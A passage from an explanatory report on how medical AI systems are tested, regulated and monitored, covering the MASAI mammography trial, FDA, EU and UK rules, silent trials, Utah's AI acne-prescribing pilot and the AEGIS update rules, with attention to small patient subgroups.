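| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
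| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial was designed to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI was no more than 20% above the standard rate, a margin set in advance. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result narrowly met this criterion. It is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

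Gommers and colleagues report that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density. In *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, Hall (2026) reports that sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. This is encouraging because ordinary screening works badly for these women, whose tumours are harder to see. But confirming an 11-point gain would take about 280 cancers among such women in each arm of the trial, and the trial had only about 420 cancers with AI and 360 without across all breast densities.

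AI did not improve sensitivity for in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports a sensitivity of 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without. Hall also reports 12 interval cancers of the aggressive triple-negative type with AI and 16 without. A difference at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time. The difference in the broader category of aggressive subtypes, 43 cancers with AI and 59 without, is also not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

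A trial of this size provides almost no information about a rare group. If a group makes up 1% of the women, each arm includes about 530 of them, of whom roughly one would be expected to have an interval cancer. To have an 80% chance of detecting that AI had doubled a group's rate of interval cancers, the trial would need about 13,400 women from that group in each arm, or a quarter of all participants. The researchers also had no data on race or ethnicity, so they could not have checked the results for racial or ethnic groups of any size. All the women attended one of four Swedish sites, which used mammography machines from one manufacturer.

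Hospitals may also install a newer version of the program than the one tested in the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the trial's version, 1.7, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The new version gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score barely changed, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update therefore seems to have helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

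Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Allegretto that the team is reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier mammogram. The team will also run the program on the control group's images. This work could reveal kinds of tumour that AI tends to miss, which can't be identified by comparing overall rates.

Neither trial measured the outcome that screening is meant to prevent. The IDx-DR trial did not measure loss of sight. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of MASAI's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

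### Routes to the US market

Few products face a trial like either of these. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines how much evidence a developer must supply. The Congressional Research Service describes three routes:

- 510(k) notification is the usual route for moderate-risk devices. The developer has to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.
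- A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device of a new kind.
- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

Most AI devices have used the 510(k) route, in which the FDA compares a new product's intended use, technology and test performance with those of an older product. The older product need not use AI, as long as the AI in the new one does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

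A finding of substantial equivalence does not establish that either product improves patients' health or that the older one worked in every subgroup. Suppose a program on the market misses 40% of a rare type of fracture, and nobody has noticed because that type makes up 1% of fractures. A new program with the same weakness can match it on every overall measure, reach the market, and serve as the standard for the next one.

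IDx-DR took the De Novo route because no autonomous diagnostic system existed to compare it with. The FDA granted the request in April 2018, three months after the company filed it. The decision created a new category, retinal diagnostic software, with rules for later products, which Innolitics reproduces. Developers must measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, give confidence intervals, and test how results vary with the camera and its operator. They must also describe the patients in the study, but the rules do not require results for separate groups of patients.

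### What the FDA's draft guidance asks about subgroups

The draft guidance of January 2025 goes further. It warns that good results in some subgroups can mask poor ones in others, and that poor results could make a device unsafe for those patients and narrow its approved use. It asks developers to plan a subgroup analysis before the study. The plan should generally cover:

- sex, age, race and ethnicity
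- disease variables, such as subtype and severity
- the clinical site and the make of equipment
- the user's skill and the device's settings, where these matter.

Breaking down test results by the factors on this list would have revealed several of the failures described earlier, such as those involving cervical hip fractures (disease subtype) and differences between hospitals (clinical site). The guidance also says that test data should generally come from sites that supplied no development data, and that developers without demographic information should explain why they lack it and how they have controlled the resulting risk.

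The FDA asks for enough patients from a subgroup to give a statistically reliable result only if the developer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise it asks the developer to make an effort to include "reasonable numbers", which it does not define. A developer that makes no claim therefore needs far fewer participants from the subgroup. The IDx-DR researchers calculated that they needed 149 people with the disease to distinguish a sensitivity of 85% from one of 75%. To make the same claim for Asian patients, the company would have needed about 630 Asian participants, which would have meant a trial of about 39,000 people with the same mix of patients. Without the claim, 12 Asian participants in the analysis were enough for authorisation.

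One argument for the FDA's approach is that if every subgroup on the list needed a reliable result, almost no developer could afford a study, and the agency would have to decide which combinations count. As a compromise, the FDA could require developers to report the number of diseased patients and a confidence interval for every group, however wide, so that doctors could see when a sensitivity of 90% is based on only ten people.

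The document is also a draft, and even a final version would contain only recommendations. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its B-list, which has lower priority than the A-list. That fiscal year ended in September 2026. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, which suggests that the work on subgroups was still unfinished.

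### Software outside the FDA's review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts diagnostic software from regulatory review if health professionals can check its advice and it meets several other conditions. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly does not qualify.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of this exclusion. It had previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options, so a program that named a single course of action would usually count as a device. Under the revised guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The Congressional Research Service calls the FDA's recent approach "somewhat deregulatory".

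The exemption's effect on small groups of patients depends on whether a doctor can detect an error by checking the basis of the software's advice. A doctor can check a recommendation that follows a published guideline against the patient's record. If the recommendation rests on a pattern learned from past patients, the doctor may see which facts the software used but cannot tell that the pattern fails in, for example, patients with sickle-cell disease. Developers of exempt software do not have to send the FDA a subgroup analysis that would reveal this failure.

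### What surveys of the evidence found

Published studies do not fill the gap. Walston and colleagues searched for studies of radiology software on sale and found 545, covering 252 products, according to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026). Only 77 of the studies (14%), covering 52 of the products, included demographic details and results for subgroups. Such reporting has not become more common over time. Among studies of tuberculosis software, 67% of the datasets were at risk of being too small to compare even the two largest subgroups, men and women.

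The FDA's public summaries of AI devices have similar gaps. In JAMA Health Forum in 2025, Lin and colleagues reviewed summaries for 691 devices and found that about 95% gave no demographic information on the patients in the tests, and nearly half did not state the study design. The agency may have received more than it published, but a hospital choosing a product has only the summary and whatever the company supplies. Outcome studies are even rarer, at 3 devices in 1,357.

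Recalls are a rough check on whether authorised products work. In a 2025 study in the same journal, Lee, Patel and colleagues examined 950 AI devices. Companies had recalled 60 of these devices in a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical testing were more likely to be recalled.

These figures are weak evidence of how well or badly a product works for small groups of patients. A recall usually begins when somebody notices a fault, and a program that crashes or measures wrongly for everyone is easy to notice. If another program misses one cancer a year in each of 100 hospitals, always in the same kind of patient, each hospital sees a single error that a human reader might also have made, so the pattern may go unnoticed and the product may never be recalled.

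### The cost of asking for more

Demanding more proof before approving a system also harms people whose disease it would have found. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, and cite studies in which eye specialists examining the retina directly detected between 33% and 73% of disease. Among 1,000 people with undetected disease, 365 would be diagnosed if half of them saw a specialist who finds 73% of cases, while 870 would be diagnosed if all of them were tested by a system with 87% sensitivity. Even if the system's sensitivity were only 50% in some group, it would find 500 of every 1,000 cases in that group.

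The MASAI trial supports the same argument. It enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and its final results appeared in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a programme that screened a million women in one year between those dates would have found about 1,400 more cancers by using AI, though some might never have caused harm.

The argument is strongest when patients would otherwise get no test, and weaker when a system replaces care that already works. In the eye example, patients who would have seen a specialist anyway are worse off if the system's sensitivity for their group drops from 73% to 50% and they skip the appointment because of a negative result.

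Some also argue that a tool needs less proof if a clinician reviews its output. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA had been considering whether to exempt several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) review. Doctors who review the output do catch many errors, but the experiments on automation bias give little reason to rely on them to catch a tool's confident mistakes in rare cases. The argument is stronger for a program that only changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans than for one whose negative result means that fewer people check the case.

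The harm from delay also depends on which evidence a regulator requires. A randomised trial of interval cancers takes years because they take years to appear. Breaking down existing test results by age, scanner and disease subtype takes very little time, and testing a finished program on stored images from a neglected group need not take much longer. Concern about delay is a good reason not to require a trial for every product, but it hardly explains why 86% of the radiology studies lacked subgroup results.

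The FDA is now weighing this trade-off for chatbots and other medical devices that use generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper proposes sorting them by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The agency may also evaluate these devices somewhat as medical boards evaluate and credential doctors.

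The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports sorting devices in this way and warns that rules badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay access to useful tools. The Chamber represents health systems and employers, as well as device makers and AI developers, who would bear the cost of stricter rules. If devices were released with more uncertainty, small patient groups would face most of the added risk, because the evidence for them is already thinnest and monitoring would take longest to detect a failure among them.

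### European and British requirements

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires an independent body to review most diagnostic software before it is sold. The manufacturer must specify which patients the product is intended for and supply clinical evidence that it works for them. The regulation sets no minimum number of patients for any subgroup, so a manufacturer can comply with evidence that is strong for the intended population as a whole but weak for some subgroups.

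The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more explicit. It treats AI in devices that need such a review as high-risk. Training and test data must be sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. Developers must look for biases that could affect health and must report the system's accuracy for specific groups in their technical documentation. These are legal duties, unlike the recommendations in the FDA's draft. But the Act does not specify which groups to examine or how precise the accuracy figures must be, so a developer could report a sensitivity based on a dozen patients. The duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the revised timetable delays them until August 2028.

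Britain has no equivalent duty. Its device regulations date from 2002 and, like the European ones, require evidence that a product suits its purpose but set no standard for subgroups. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started the AI Airlock in 2024 to work out how to regulate AI products that do not fit these rules well. Companies volunteer, and the agency studies with them what evidence a product should have. Taking part does not amount to approval, and the programme imposes no requirement for small groups on anyone outside it, though it could shape later rules. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American regulators discussed new frameworks for generative AI at an industry conference in Boston in October 2026.

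## Local testing, staged introduction and monitoring

A regulator judges a product on the patients in the developer's studies, but a hospital that buys it has different patients, scanners and staff. A careful hospital introduces the system in steps. It tests the system on its own past patients, then runs it on current patients with the output hidden from their doctors. Next it releases the system to a limited group while doctors review every result, and it widens use only when the system meets criteria written down beforehand. These steps can catch faults that affect many patients, but they are much less likely to catch faults confined to a small patient group, because one hospital sees so few of its members.

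### Testing on past patients

The hospital first tests the system on consecutive patients from recent years, none of whom supplied training data, and compares its output with their confirmed diagnoses. Including poor images and awkward cases shows how often the system declines to answer. The hospital also needs this test to choose a threshold. The right threshold for the Epic Sepsis Model varied widely between sites, so a hospital that copied another site's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

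Ning, Volovici and colleagues (2023), in *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare*, argue that testing a model on new data from the population it is meant for is more useful than testing it in distant places. They discuss a German score that predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Hearts restarted in 43.8% of the German patients but only 8.2% of patients in a study of several Asian countries, where researchers had to reset the score's baseline.

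Good results at a similar hospital do not replace a local test. Two European studies with rates of 44% and 50%, close to the German figure, found poor calibration in some subgroups, while another with a rate of 28% found good calibration.

### Silent trials

Testing a system on old records can overstate its accuracy, because the records may include results that arrived after the system would have had to give its answer. A silent trial avoids this problem because the system can use only the data available at the time.

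Kwong and colleagues at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children published such a trial in 2022. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUROC had been 0.90 in development but was 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had changed. They decided to correct the model and repeat the silent trial before starting a clinical trial. On two further sets of patients, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91.

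The failure harmed no one, since no doctor had seen the predictions. It was also easy to detect because it affected infants in general. Dutta and colleagues' silent trial of the sepsis model was large but included too few cases of sepsis in pregnancy to measure the model's accuracy for pregnant patients. A silent trial also cannot show how doctors will respond to the output. The hospital must decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output suggests a dangerous illness that doctors seem to have missed.

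### The written safety case

Before releasing the system to anyone, the hospital can write a safety case, which sets out the claim that the system is safe enough, the argument for that claim and the evidence for it. An accompanying hazard list gives each way the system could harm a patient, the likely causes, how severe and likely the harm is, and the measures that reduce it.

England's two clinical-safety standards for health software are DCB0129, which applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160, which applies to the organisation that puts the product into use. Both require a hazard log, a safety case report and a clinician who takes responsibility for them. Because the standards cover health software in general, they give little guidance on how to argue that a trained model is safe. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides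 a way to make that argument. Its six stages are defining the model's role in the wider system, setting its safety requirements, and then assuring the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Each stage produces evidence for one part of the argument.

Take the skin program and the man with the pink melanoma. The hospital's entry might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The program clears a melanoma that lacks dark pigment, and treatment starts months late |
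| Claim | The program flags at least 95% of these melanomas |
| Argument | The training data included them, and the program met the target on separate test cases |
| Evidence | It flagged 19 of the 20 in the hospital's archive |

The observed sensitivity is exactly 95%, but the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%, so the evidence doesn't support the claim. AMLAS can show where the argument lacks evidence, but the hospital would still have to collect the cases. With one miss, it would need 93 such melanomas to support the claim. If they make up 5% of all melanomas and the hospital diagnoses 40 melanomas a year, that would take more than 46 years.

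The hospital can instead make a claim it can test. For example, it could require a dermatologist to examine every pink lump, whatever the program's answer. The claim would then be that nurses recognise pink lumps and refer them, which the hospital can check on the many harmless ones it sees. This approach would lead to more referrals, and it works only for dangers already on the hazard list.

### Staged release and Utah's acne pilot

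A pilot in Utah shows how a limited release can work. On 5 October 2026, the state began letting an app from Nolla Health prescribe creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. The app scores photographs of the patient's face and chooses from a fixed list of treatments. The pilot excludes severe acne, pregnant patients and people with a weakened immune system, among others, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

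Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the app issues it. Until about the 500th patient, they review every prescription afterward, and from then on they check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports weekly sampling, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports monthly checks of at least 10%.

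Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) sets out the conditions the app must meet to advance, in addition to reaching a certain number of patients. The app's prescriptions must agree with the doctors' judgement at least 95% of the time, and it must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient who does not qualify for the drug.

If every case goes well, the usual zero-miss bound limits how common serious errors can be. The table applies it to all patients and to a group that makes up 1% of them:

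| Patients without a serious error | Highest true error rate, all patients | Expected patients from the 1% group | Highest true error rate in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 1 | 95% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5 | 45% |

The first 100 patients therefore provide almost no evidence about the small group, and may include none of its members. The agreement rule doesn't help, because the app could be wrong about all five members of a group and still agree with the doctors on 95 of 100 patients.

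The rule on hard stops is stricter but also depends on luck. If 2% of patients should be stopped and the app misses half of them, it still has a 37% chance of getting through 100 patients without a miss. Over 500 patients the chance falls below 1%, so the second stage is a much better test than the first. However, it finds errors only after patients have received their prescriptions.

Sampling makes rare errors harder to find. If one prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong and doctors check 10%, they will see about one error for every 10,000 prescriptions the app issues and miss about nine others. Utah has other ways to notice harm. Cybernews reports that Nolla must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes weekly check-ins with patients and monthly reports to the state.

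These safeguards seem reasonable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The same numbers would be far too small for a program that tells people they don't have cancer, because a serious error may go unnoticed for years.

Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect standard, because doctors can make the same mistake as the app from the same photographs, or accept its choice. They could avoid being swayed by the app if they recorded their own decision before seeing its choice. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a paper by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who say effective review requires clinicians to know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice.

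Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, used larger stages. Doctors were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. This is below the 95% required in the acne pilot, though the two tasks differ. Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data, and the state has started an independent review.

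### Monitoring after full release

Once a system is in full use, the hospital can track its inputs, its outputs and the confirmed outcomes. Inputs include patients' ages, blood results and the properties of images. A common check, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the old and new values of a measurement:

gap = largest difference, over all values x, between the share of old values at or below x and the share of new values at or below x

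One way to detect changes in an algorithm's inputs is to compare the share of values at or below each level in two periods and find the largest gap. If 40% of last year's patients were aged 50 or under and 55% of this month's are, the largest gap for age is at least 15 percentage points. This check doesn't need diagnoses, so it can detect a change such as a new scanner within days. But not every change in the inputs harms accuracy, and accuracy can fall even when the inputs look the same.

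The test is also insensitive to changes in small groups. Even if a measurement changes completely in 1% of patients, the gap grows by at most one percentage point. At the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need more than 18,000 new patients for a gap that small to be significant, even with a very large set of old records.

Outputs, such as the share of patients flagged, are just as quick to track. A sudden jump may indicate a fault or a real outbreak, so someone has to investigate.

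Only confirmed outcomes show whether the system was right, and they often arrive late. A cancer missed at screening may take two years to cause symptoms. Treatment can also change the outcome. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the correct alert then looks like a false alarm.

Monitoring is also difficult because hospitals usually investigate only the patients whom the system flags. Suppose 500 people have a disease and the system flags 450 of them. Of the 50 it clears, ten return with symptoms within a year. The hospital's records then show that the system found 450 of 460 known cases, or 98%, although its true sensitivity is 90%. If the true sensitivity fell to 70% and a fifth of the missed patients still returned, the records would show 92%.

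The hospital can correct for this by giving a random sample of cleared patients the full diagnostic examination. This is expensive for a rare disease. If 0.5% of 100,000 people have the disease, and the system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it clears about 89,600 people, of whom 50 are ill. Finding one of those 50 would take about 1,800 examinations on average.

Monitoring would protect small groups poorly even if every patient's outcome were known. Among the same 100,000 people screened in a year, a group that makes up 1% has 1,000 members. At a prevalence of 0.5%, five of them have the disease. If sensitivity in the group falls from 90% to 70%, the expected number of missed cases rises from 0.5 to 1.5 a year. Across the whole programme, that number rises from 50 to 51, which is too small a change to notice.

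Monitoring the group separately reveals a failure only slowly. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever the system misses at least two of the group's patients in a year. If five patients in the group have the disease each year and sensitivity is unchanged, this would happen by chance in 8% of years. After the fall in sensitivity to 70%, it would happen in 47% of years, so the hospital would be more likely than not to overlook the failure in the first year. With 20 such groups, it could expect one or two false alarms a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital would need 25 diseased patients from the group, which would take five years of screening.

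Reports of harm do not fill this gap. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Babic and colleagues, who found 943 adverse event reports for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. The US reporting system collects individual incidents, and a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as one.

### Updates approved in advance

Hospitals and manufacturers may respond to falling accuracy by changing the model, but an update can also do harm. Most AI devices are locked after approval and do not learn from new patients, according to one of the AEGIS researchers, whom Newsbeast quotes. In the United States, a manufacturer can get permission for certain updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain:

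- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including how it will manage data and retrain the model
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how it will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. This could help a neglected group, since a company could retrain its model on more of those patients without waiting for another review. But if the plan calls for testing only overall accuracy, an update can improve the average while making the group's results worse.

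In Britain, an independent commission has also recommended change-control plans, staged authorisation and more monitoring of products in use, according to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Under one proposal, clinicians would try new models under close supervision before wider use, which Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* compares to a learner driver's "L plate". The government has accepted all 44 recommendations and promised a full implementation plan by spring 2027, Agência Brasil's *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026) reports.

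### The AEGIS decision rules

Change-control plans need precise rules for accepting or rejecting an update. Researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet proposed such rules in AEGIS, published in npj Digital Medicine on 13 October 2026. AEGIS trains each new version on one set of data, tests every version on a second, fixed set that is never used for training, and uses the newest batch of patients to check whether conditions have changed. After each batch, the software makes one decision about the new version and another about the version already in use.

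For a sepsis model, Afdideh and colleagues checked the new version in this order:

1. Reject it if its sensitivity on the fixed set is below 65%.
2. Send it for clinical review if sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 percentage points below that of the first approved version.
3. Approve it with extra monitoring if 30% to 70% of the tracked measurements have shifted significantly, or if there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
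4. Otherwise approve it.

Separately, AEGIS raises an alarm about the version in use if that version's sensitivity on the newest patients is below 65% or clearly worse than on the fixed set, or if more than 90% of the measurements have shifted.

The researchers ran 11 versions on the records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from one hospital, with some patients from a second. They reserved 4,067 patients for the fixed set and damaged some later batches on purpose. AEGIS approved the first six versions. The others went as follows:

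| Version | Newest batch | Sensitivity on the fixed set | Measurements shifted | Decision on the new version | Alarm about the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 80.9% | 41% | Approve with monitoring | No |
| 7 | Ordinary patients | 70.2% | 0% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with distorted values | 69.7% | 100% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Ordinary patients | 82.4% | 3% | Approve | No |
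| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted values and diagnoses | 42.8% | 100% | Reject | Yes |

The decision on version 8 contradicts the stated rules. Its sensitivity was 2.6 points below the first approved version's 72.3%, so it should have gone for clinical review, as version 7 did after a smaller drop. The rules also have a gap, because a shift in 80% of the measurements would trigger neither extra monitoring nor the alarm for major shifts.

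The rules also do little to protect small groups. If a new version missed every sepsis case in a group that accounted for 2% of cases, and performed as before on everyone else, overall sensitivity would fall by at most about 1.4 points, assuming the group's sensitivity had been average. That is within the 1.5-point tolerance. AEGIS calculates a fairness score from differences between demographic groups, but Afdideh and colleagues call it simplified, and it cannot cover a disease subtype that nobody has labelled.

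The fixed set also contains only about 360 sepsis cases, if sepsis was as common there as in the first training set (8.8%). The drop that led to version 7's review would then amount to seven or eight patients. For small samples, the researchers recommend confidence intervals instead of simple cutoffs.

A second test, on software that outlines brain tumours, involved a real change in the patients. The fixed test set contained 200 scans taken after treatment. When Afdideh and colleagues added scans from before surgery to the training data, the model became better at outlining tumours on the incoming scans. On the fixed set, its overlap with the experts' outlines rose to 0.742, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then fell to 0.698. AEGIS rejected the last five versions because they scored lower on the fixed set than the best approved version, although all five were above the minimum of 0.676. A fixed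 test set with enough patients of the earlier kinds can therefore protect them when newer kinds dominate the training data.

Both tests are simulations with illustrative thresholds. The sepsis model used measurements from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, which would not be available when a doctor needed a prediction.

### Hospitals too small to test alone

The reason to repeat local tests is that a single external validation covers only one version of a product, in one place and period. The Toronto model failed on new patients at its researchers' own hospital. A hospital is more likely to catch such a failure if it repeats its test each year and after every update or change of scanner.

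But many hospitals have too few patients to test a system reliably. A hospital that screens 10,000 people a year for a disease with a prevalence of 0.5% will see about 50 cases. If the system flags 45 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The hospital would see a patient from the 1% group with the disease only about once every two years. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that local samples can be too small, and allow tests on similar populations when there is a compelling need. They also suggest that developers build new models for new populations, which a hospital without statisticians could hardly do itself.

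Hospitals can pool their results by reporting, for each patient group, how many confirmed cases the system flagged and how many it missed. Two hundred hospitals of this size would together see about 100 diseased patients from the 1% group each year, so in three months they could collect the 25 needed to detect a fall from 90% to 70%. They would have to use the same definitions and record the software version and threshold. They would also have to look for missed disease in the same way, or the combined figures would repeat the bias towards flagged patients.

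Pooling works best for finding failures that depend on the patient, such as a missed subtype of cancer, but it can hide a failure at a single hospital. If a new scanner lowers sensitivity from 90% to 70% at one of the 200 hospitals, pooled sensitivity falls only to 89.9%. Each hospital therefore still needs its own checks on inputs, rejected images and the share of patients flagged. These checks require far fewer patients than an audit of rare groups.

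Shared testing bodies could provide the specialists and test data that small hospitals lack. For example, TEF-Health, a European testing organisation, is to validate systems for a Nordic initiative on health data (Karolinska Institutet, 2026). A body like this could gather enough rare cases to test each new version before hospitals install it. It would have to keep those cases from developers, who might otherwise tune their products to pass.
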